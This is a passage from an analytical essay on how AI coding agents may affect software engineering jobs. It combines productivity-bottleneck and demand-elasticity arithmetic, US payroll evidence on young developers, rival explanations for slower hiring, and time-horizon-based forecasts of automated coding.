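| 16% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 29% | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 53% | 1.36 | 1.91 | 2.13 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If 40% of the work takes almost no time, the engineer works at most 1.67 times as fast. Five days of work then take three, so three engineers can do what five did before. Agents cannot raise this limit by getting better at the same 40%.

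A tenfold productivity gain requires agents to take over at least 90% of the work. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) recounts the software engineer Fred Brooks's decades-old argument that no single technology would bring such a gain, because much of the difficulty of software lies in understanding the problem. Similarly, *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) reports that in a large organisation, even a tenfold gain in coding productivity led to only modest gains across the whole development process.

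The formula holds the other work fixed, so its limit can be too high or too low. More code can mean more review, as Chen and Stratton found. If the three remaining days grow to three and a half, the limit falls from 1.67 to 1.43. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) cites a large company where output doubled under a productivity mandate and so did the load on reviewers.

However, $s$ can also grow as agents take on more kinds of work. Agents that only type code save a Microsoft developer about a tenth of the week, but agents that also debug, test, refactor and handle support tickets save much more. Time horizons measure progress on the kinds of work that already count towards $s$, not whether agents can do other kinds.

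### Cheaper software and the demand for it

If each engineer produces more, the number of engineers depends on how much more software customers buy. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, $e$. A 1% fall in price raises sales by about 0.5% if $e = 0.5$ and by about 1.5% if $e = 1.5$.

Suppose productivity rises by a factor of $A$ and the price falls in proportion, to $1/A$ of what it was. Customers then buy $A^e$ times as much. Each unit takes $1/A$ as much engineering, so employment changes by a factor of

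$$A^{e} \times \frac{1}{A} = A^{e-1}$$

| Productivity, $A$ | Employment at $e = 0.5$ | Employment at $e = 1$ | Employment at $e = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | −8% | unchanged | +8% |
| 1.67 | −23% | unchanged | +29% |
| 3.33 | −45% | unchanged | +83% |
| 10 | −68% | unchanged | +216% |

The same technical progress can shrink the profession by a quarter or enlarge it by more than a quarter. In Imas's example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day, and they learn to make ten each. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

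The formula assumes that companies pass the whole saving on to customers, that engineers' pay does not change, and that engineering is the only cost. The last assumption matters a lot. If engineers account for half the price of a product, and hosting, marketing and sales for the rest, an $A$ of 1.67 cuts the engineering cost per unit by 40% but the price by only 20%. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 40% more, but each unit takes 40% less labour, so employment falls by 16% instead of rising by 29% as under the formula's assumptions. Employment would stay level only if the elasticity were about 2.3.

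The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same at every price, but customers may buy much more software after the first price cuts and then run out of uses for it. Voss's forecast that the world's need for software has no upper limit assumes that this never happens.

In May 2026, Dario Amodei described a gentler future than he had in January, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans responds that lawyers in that position might have less legal work to do. In the bottleneck formula, automating 90% of a job makes each person ten times as productive, so customers would have to buy ten times as much for everyone to keep a job.

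### Why the remaining work may gain value

The analysis so far assumes that an hour of the remaining work is worth the same after automation as before. The O-ring argument drops that assumption. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 to describe production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker whose output is found by multiplying together the quality of each task. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

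Suppose an engineer has five essential tasks and spends eight hours on each. Each task starts at quality 1, quality rises in proportion to time, and the value of the output is the product of the five qualities. If an agent takes over two tasks at quality 1, the engineer can spend 13 hours and 20 minutes on each of the other three, which raises their quality to 1.67. The value of the output then rises from 1 to $1.67^3$, or about 4.6.

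The agent could even do its tasks worse than the engineer did, down to a quality of about 0.46, without lowering the total value of the output. At a quality of 0.4, the output would be worth about a quarter less than before, because the agent's mistakes would reduce the value of everyone else's work.

The gain of 4.6 assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the gain is 2.2. The model also assumes that every task is essential, so it fits a bank's payment system better than a prototype that someone will throw away next week.

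Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, and that workers' income can rise when machines take over only some of the tasks. They also find that automation may be profitable only if a company automates several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. In the example, an engineer with only one task left can spend all 40 hours on it and reach a quality of 5. Replacing the engineer with an agent that only matches the quality they used to reach in eight hours is then not worthwhile, unless the salary saved makes up for the lower quality.

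Imas adds that companies have more reason to automate the last remaining task than the first of twenty, because only automating the last one lets them stop paying a salary. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

Rising value need not help everyone in the profession. According to Gans, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson showed that the effect depends on whether the automated tasks required more or less expertise than the rest of the job. If agents take over routine coding and leave the design of complicated systems, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. If agents take over the hardest debugging, more people can do the remaining work, so employment may rise while pay falls.

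### Responsibility and unwritten knowledge

Some of an engineer's value may not fit on any list of tasks. Arvind Narayanan made this point about radiology in a post that Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Narayanan knew of no specific task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He suggested that the model of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete, and that it seems plausible mainly for jobs we don't know well. Licensing rules and growing demand for scans could also explain the growth in radiologists, so the example does not prove that the model leaves something out.

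Context is one candidate for the missing part. Ho notes that if jobs were only sums of short tasks, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Such an AI could not, because the tasks depend on each other and it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026) argues that senior engineers lose time correcting agents and new employees who don't know a company's unwritten rules.

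But some of this knowledge can be written down. Bakal's team at Yahoo turned such rules into 87 sets of instructions for agents, and 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Doing this badly can make agents worse, as in a study Bakal cites where simple files of background information lowered agents' success rates and raised the cost of running them by more than 20%.

Responsibility may last longer than unwritten knowledge as a reason to employ engineers. When a payment system loses money, customers and regulators want a person who can explain what happened. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) cites research showing that professionals keep final responsibility in several fields with high exposure to AI, including programming.

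How many jobs this protects depends on what responsibility involves. If it only means signing off, one engineer can approve the work of a thousand agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a stricter standard, in which outcomes must be traceable to people who properly understand the system. The number of engineers would then have to grow with the number of systems to be understood. The paper also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automation erodes the skills people need for the hard tasks it leaves them.

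### If agents take the rest as well

Someone who expects agents to replace engineers can accept all of this arithmetic and still deny that the remaining work will stay with people. Chess offers a precedent, although its fixed rules and clear winner make it better suited to machines than deciding what to build. According to the essayist Dominic Coey (2026), the best players working with a computer beat both the best computers and the best people from 2005 until around 2014, after which the human partner no longer helped.

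Agents could take over code review next. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents now find so many defects that the extra ones a human reviewer catches no longer justify the time. Anthropic's own test gives this limited support. Automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, all of which had got past the company's existing safeguards, but would have missed the rest. If agents did take over review, and review fills 15% of the week, the share of work in the example that takes almost no time would rise from 40% to 55%, and the maximum speed-up from 1.67 to 2.22.

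Companies can also reorganise the work so that agents take over even steps that people do better. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps, where AI can do several neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose an agent can do steps one and three of a job, but an engineer is better at step two. The engineer needs 30 minutes to do that step, or 50 minutes to repair the agent's version. The engineer also needs 25 minutes to check each unbroken stretch of the agent's work. If the engineer does step two, there are two stretches to check, and the job takes 80 minutes of human time. If the agent does all three steps, there is only one, and the job takes 75 minutes.

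Demirer and colleagues find that, in existing automation, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, which fits their model. In an earlier version of their work, firms also redraw the boundaries between jobs to suit the new division of work. An estimate that assumes the job of software engineer will stay the same would miss this. Gans expects such changes to come quickly in software, as companies separate oversight, client contact and technical work.

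Supervision may then take far fewer people. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of a single developer who uses AI to do the work of a whole squad in an established company. One case is little evidence of how often this works, but employment can fall even if engineers are still needed. If agents do 40% of the work without any engineer time and halve the time the rest takes, each engineer does 3.33 times as much. At an elasticity of 0.5, that cuts employment by 45%.

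Growth economists have a similar dispute about the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains will not come until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, the steps that hold production back. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly in the long run, even where machines eventually take over everything. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts Jones's model but disputes the timing, expecting AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever remaining tasks growth requires. As Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the two camps differ largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints.

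Companies will still need some engineers if agents can't do at least one essential part of the work, or if customers or regulators insist that a person do it. Keeping as many engineers as today also requires demand for software to grow as fast as productivity. If demand grows more slowly, companies will need fewer engineers, which could happen even if agents never improve again. Companies will need none only if agents master every essential task, including those that no benchmark covers. In that case, growth in demand would not save the profession, because companies could produce any amount of software without engineers.

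## What employment data show about software engineers

Theory cannot predict how fast demand for software will grow, but employment data can show what has happened to engineers' jobs so far.

In the United States, the number of people who program for a living is still growing, but slowly. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve Board economists, covers the ten occupations that rely most on programming, which employed about 5.8 million people in late 2022. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. The group includes some physicists and network administrators. Its largest occupation is software developers, and the results were similar without them. Software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, according to *The data does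 not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026).

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects developer jobs to grow by about 175,000, or 10%, from 2025 to 2035, according to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026). That is just under 1% a year, close to the pace Crane and Soto measured after ChatGPT's release.

Vacancies have swung much more than employment. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) points out that US software postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. On the job site Indeed, developer postings fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat from 2024. They have risen by almost 15% since Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%, according to DoNews. So developer postings rose as coding agents came into wide use. But after a fall of more than half, a 15% rise still leaves them more than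 40% below where they started. The rise may have ended. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 tech companies.

Beginners have gained little from the recovery. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that senior and AI-related roles led the recovery, and DoNews attributes 71% of the growth to senior roles. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (2026) reports that postings for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. Average pay has changed less. Lemire reports that it rose slightly to about \$148,000 a year, and Crane and Soto found no break in coders' wages in 2022.

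There is less evidence from other countries. In the United Kingdom, 48% of firms plan to increase their software hiring, according to The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026). The figure comes from CodeYourFuture, which trains people for tech jobs. Firms also don't always carry out their hiring plans. In Australia, the number of developer jobs is growing but applicants can't get hired, according to Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026).

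### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for companies employing more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI, then compared employment of people of the same age across the groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

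In an August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended their data to June 2026, following between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of companies. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups. The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

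The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. Separation rates fell for young workers in both the most and the least exposed jobs.

The headcount of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak in the 2025 data, according to the think tank AEI. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines for this age group, modest ones for the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

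Agents might well cause this pattern, since an agent that matches METR's newcomers competes more directly with a recent graduate than with someone who has run the same system for ten years. But the gap began in 2023, when time horizons were only a few minutes.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares exposed and less exposed young workers within the same company, which removes anything that affects the whole company equally. With this method, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The researchers attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes, and the steep fall among young developers to several factors. Even in 2024, no agent had a horizon of much more than an hour, so companies were not yet replacing graduates with agents that could do a day's work alone. AI may still have reduced hiring by making existing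 staff faster, or because managers expected better tools soon.

The August revision also tests how much of the gap remains after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how much less employment grew between November 2022 and June 2026 for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than for those in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
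|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, and after all three adjustments, chance alone could explain what remains. It is unclear, though, whether to adjust for education. The adjustment rightly removes the pandemic's effect if it left graduates less well prepared, but it also removes part of AI's effect if AI is best at the knowledge people learn at college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the education adjustment as the two ends of a range.

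The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was two points between 2022 and 2024, compared with about 13 in ADP's records. The survey's margin of error includes zero. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. That makes the ADP figures more credible for developers than for the economy as a whole.

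### Coders compared with their industries

Crane and Soto studied coders of all ages to see whether growth had slowed in their occupation or in the industries that employ them. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, 100 of them coders, and grows by 10%. If the need for coders in particular hasn't changed, it should now employ 110 coders. If it employs 104, six jobs are missing for a reason specific to coders. Crane and Soto did this calculation across all industries and compared the result with the actual number of coders.

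Since ChatGPT came out, coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly relative to this benchmark. After three years, there are roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of the people who would have held them will have found work in other occupations, perhaps using the same skills. Hiring by AI companies offsets little of the slowdown, since even six times the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be less than 2% of American coders.

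The method removes the effects of anything that shrinks or expands a whole industry, such as a fall in demand for its products. It can't distinguish AI from another change that affected only coders at about the same time. The evidence from timing that AI is the cause is mixed. The gap widened significantly only in the middle of 2024, after companies had had time to try the tools, but a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto think the test probably failed to separate the end of the pandemic from a later change.

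The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

### Why other studies find little effect

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small. It cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found fairly stable employment in occupations highly exposed to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by about the same amount among the most exposed workers (0.77 percentage points) as among the least exposed (0.85).

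These findings are compatible with a sharp fall in junior hiring. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of workers in the ADP sample in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A 19% shortfall among that 57% is only about 0.8% of total employment, which is easy to miss in national figures. Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out graduates who have never had a job, since they have no previous occupation. Crane and Soto found that coder employment grew more slowly but did not decline, so checking only whether it is rising can miss the slowdown.

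Other researchers compare people or companies that use AI with those that don't. A large Danish study linked workers' AI use to company data and found that their tasks changed but their employment, hours and earnings did not. At companies that bought AI tools through the payments firm Ramp, employment grew by 10% in the two years after adoption. That is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to buy new tools, and Ramp's customers are disproportionately tech firms. The Danish evidence is stronger, but it covers only people who have jobs, so it can't show what happened to people who were never hired.

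### Rival causes

Interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and two studies cited by SIEPR found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. Economists at Google also blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that rates matter most in jobs such as construction, which have little exposure to AI, and that the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But they measured each occupation's sensitivity to rates using data from before 2020, mostly from industries that make goods, and they accept that this may understate how much the 2022 increases affected office work, including software.

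Companies also hired heavily during the pandemic. According to Crane and Soto, employment in the software industry grew by 10.4% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then barely grew. In the industries that employ the most coders, employment has now returned to about the level that pre-pandemic growth would predict. Over-hiring could therefore explain much of the slowdown in those industries so far. It doesn't easily explain why coders now make up a smaller share of their staff, unless they had over-hired coders in particular.

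A tax change affected software more directly. From 2022, American companies had to deduct the cost of research and development, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of all at once. A start-up that spent all its revenue on developers could owe tax even if it made no profit. Studies disagree about whether companies cut research spending in response. Crane and Soto found that coder employment also slowed in industries that do less software development, where the tax change should matter less, but they think the question needs more research.

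Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test both explanations by leaving out computer occupations. The gap for young workers hardly changes, so over-hiring in tech and the tax rule can't fully explain it for young workers in general. But this comparison leaves out developers, so those causes could still account for much of what happened to them.

The evidence on offshoring has the same limitation. If a job can be done from home, a company may also be able to move it abroad. The gap for young workers appears even in occupations that can't be done remotely, so offshoring and remote work cannot be its only cause. But developers can work remotely, so this doesn't rule out either cause for them. Other researchers, using online profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this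 in ADP's records, and they think the different data sets may explain the disagreement.

AI can also reduce hiring without doing any of the work, if companies spend money on computers instead of staff. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies' AI-related investment will exceed \$1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles." An engineer who loses a job this way loses it because of AI, but not because an agent could do it.

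### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The total covers all occupations, not only engineers. It leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave, which are the main way young workers have lost ground. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a larger effect, a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI.

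The monthly figures are a good reason to be careful with companies' explanations for job cuts. According to Challenger, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. Agents improved considerably over those five months, so if companies were cutting jobs as soon as agents could do them, the number should not have fallen by 97%.

Companies that hired too many people have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, since this makes them sound efficient and avoids admitting a mistake. SIEPR cites news reports in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused tech companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs and the investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for overstaffed companies to cut jobs. Both men have a stake in AI's reputation, and Altman's doubt carries some weight because he might be expected to exaggerate what AI can do.

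The reasons companies give can also understate AI's role. A manager who doesn't replace a departing engineer because the team now uses agents has no reason to announce it. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects are clearer in merged roles and jobs that companies choose not to fill than in layoffs.

Executives' forecasts, such as the SAP chief executive's prediction of a company without developers, are even weaker evidence. SAP's future headcount by job title would test that prediction better than anything the company says now.

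### What headcounts can't show

Stable employment doesn't prove that a job is safe from automation. Crane and Soto applied their method to bank tellers, whose work cash machines partly took over. The number of tellers in the United States stayed flat from about 1980, partly because branches became cheaper, so banks opened more of them. But it fell greatly relative to the number of other bank staff. The number of engineers could likewise hold steady for years while agents took over more and more of their tasks.

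Companies also take time to adopt new tools. By late 2026, a quarter of American workplaces used AI, according to Goldman. Businesses invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s. The argument from slow adoption is weaker for software, because more than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI. If current tools could replace most engineers, larger cuts should have begun to appear there by now. However, the strongest agents are only months old, and the latest payroll data end in the summer of 2026.

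A fall in junior hiring doesn't prove that agents do juniors' work. Hiring and dismissing people is expensive, so a company that expects agents to take over routine coding next year may stop recruiting graduates now, before its engineers become more productive. Crane and Soto point out that slower growth in coder employment would look the same whether agents had already made engineers more productive or employers only expected them to. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of executives which found that some employers do act on such expectations.

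Later data may show which of the two explanations is correct. A company that stopped hiring juniors too early would have more work than its staff and agents could finish, and would have to start recruiting again or accept delays. A company whose agents can do the juniors' work would keep producing as much software without new graduates. Testing this requires records of each company's output as well as its headcount, but payroll data contain only headcount.

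## Forecasts that start from task length

Payroll records only show what employers did up to last summer, so predicting whether companies will need engineers in two or three years requires a forecast. The best-developed forecasts started from METR's time horizon. The forecasters take the latest horizon and its doubling time, and choose the horizon and success rate at which an AI would count as an automated programmer. They then estimate when AI will reach that level, adding time for whatever the benchmark leaves out.

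### A date from four numbers

The simplest version takes one line of arithmetic. If the horizon is now $h$ and doubles every $D$ months, the job requires a horizon of $H$, and agents need $g$ times as long a horizon on the benchmark as on the job, then

$$\text{months to wait} = D \,\log_2\frac{gH}{h}$$

Here $h$ is 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. $H$ is one working month of 167 hours, the endpoint METR chose in 2025. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, explains that METR followed the researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would also outdo people at writing large applications or founding start-ups.

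Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes 3.4 doublings, or about 12 months at 3.6 months each, which gives a date in the spring of 2027. If agents need a horizon ten times as long on the benchmark as on real work, that adds 3.3 doublings, or another 12 months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, these two steps take about 24 and 23 months, which moves the date to early 2030.

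The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the current task length, so errors in that length change the date fairly little. METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Using the ends of that range instead of 16 hours puts the one-month horizon between 6 and 16 months away. Showing that the benchmark overstates agents' task lengths by a factor of ten would therefore delay the forecast by a year without otherwise refuting it.

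The argument is much weaker if the gap grows. Suppose agents start with a horizon of 1.6 hours on real work, a tenth of the benchmark figure, and that the real-work horizon doubles every seven months while the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6. The real-work horizon would then take 47 months to reach one month, instead of 24. By then the benchmark horizon would be about 67 working years, and the gap would have grown from tenfold to 800-fold. There is some reason to worry that the gap will grow, since OpenAI's internal figures show agents improving more slowly on the company's own work than on benchmarks.

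The formula also fails if the job needs an ability that the benchmark doesn't measure. If an agent can't tell when a customer has asked for the wrong feature, passing longer tasks with complete instructions won't teach it to, so no value of $g$ corrects for this. In METR's note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon. It might be able to replace a person who gets a manager's usual feedback on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer as to which the horizon means, because METR's suite has no tasks with a person in the loop.

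### How long is long enough?

Few people agree on $H$. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The definition leaves out deciding which experiments to run.

Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks on METR's suite, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland reasoned that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about six months on real work, timed against the best people, and that METR's suite may represent real work so poorly that only a far longer horizon on it would guarantee this.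 Lifland's central estimate for the suite is about twenty times the horizon needed on real work.

They also had to guess whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, 45% that it would shrink and 10% that it would grow. In their simulation, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if the doubling time is shrinking, and 10% more if it is growing. The table applies those rules to the simple example, starting from 16 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months and a working year of 2,000 hours.

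| Required horizon | Doublings | Months if doublings speed up | Months if constant | Months if they slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Two years | 8.0 | 21 | 29 | 41 |
| Ten years | 10.3 | 24 | 37 | 60 |
| 1,200 years | 17.2 | 30 | 62 | 149 |

These are 50% horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic used 80% horizons, which have mostly been a fifth to a tenth as long. Using those here would add 8 to 12 months at a constant pace.

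The shape of the curve hardly matters if a one-month horizon is enough, but it moves the date by three years if the requirement is ten years. In the column where doublings speed up, even an infinite horizon arrives after 36 months, because the ever-shorter doubling times add up to a finite total. Kwa makes the same point about the AI Futures Project's model, in which one parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating that parameter.

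The argument that doublings will get faster is based on how people work. Someone who can plan, keep notes and split up a project can handle a two-year project much as they handle a one-year project. The AI Futures Project therefore expects an AI to need more new skills to extend its horizon from one second to one day than from one year to 100,000 years. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which it could never reach by doubling at a constant rate.

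At first, the measurements gave little support for faster-than-exponential growth. METR tried fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, to models released up to March 2025, and found that plain exponential growth fitted much better. Growth has sped up since 2024, but another explanation is that AI companies began to use far more reinforcement learning, which they can't keep increasing at that rate once it takes up most of their training computation. The flat stretch that Fithian found between two and thirty minutes is a further reason for caution about any straight line. The best models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years took little improvement in ability.

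### Putting a length on the gap

Forecasters can also list the abilities that a benchmark leaves out and estimate how long each will take to arrive, instead of multiplying the horizon by a guess. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in a second model. It starts from the point at which AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research problems that METR also uses, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap. They and two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated these times in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

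| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large code bases (over 500,000 lines) | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

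In all three columns, more than half of the forecast time comes from rows other than the horizon row. The column totals are about 43, 33 and 75 months, though adding medians gives only a rough total. The forecasters therefore disagreed much more about the other gaps than about task length.

The row about vague goals comes closest to the problem an engineer has when a customer writes "exports feel slow", and its estimates run from 3 to 18 months. Lifland and Jurkovic based theirs on how much worse agents do on RE-Bench when they can't make several attempts and keep the best one. That drop measures how much agents depend on a score, not whether they can find out what somebody wants.

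A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasts of this kind have a poor track record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal, although people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The last row of the table allows for this objection, but nobody can know whether three months or fifteen is enough.

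Errors in the modelling have moved the forecast dates as much as progress in AI has. A coding mistake made Lifland's median about nine months too early. The AI Futures Project's rebuilt model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved the date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's central assumptions from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could code unaided. Another two came from projecting slower growth in staff and computing power and from counting the computation that experiments need. The group said that these modelling improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had.

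### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project's later forecasts use three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

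The first two definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so neither implies that a company would dismiss its engineers. Suppose a company would finish 100 features a month with only its engineers, 110 with only AI agents, and 250 with both. It would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so it has an Automated Coder. But if it dismissed the engineers, it would finish 140 fewer features a month.

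By August 2026 the group no longer relied mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses" because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. It assumes the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

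This avoids the dispute about how long a horizon is long enough, but it depends on measurements that are at least as poor. Kokotajlo took 1.04 from METR's second trial and treated it as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. If the forecast starts from that value and the other two numbers stay the same, the date moves to the spring of 2030. If it starts from 4, the average in Anthropic's staff survey, the date moves to the autumn of 2027.

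On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

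The largest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance of reaching that figure by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of estimating a date from the 1.7 figure.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
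| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

Five methods agree to within about 18 months, but their agreement is less persuasive than it looks because they share inputs. Most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures about itself, or both. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The group had also admitted in August that it might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views.

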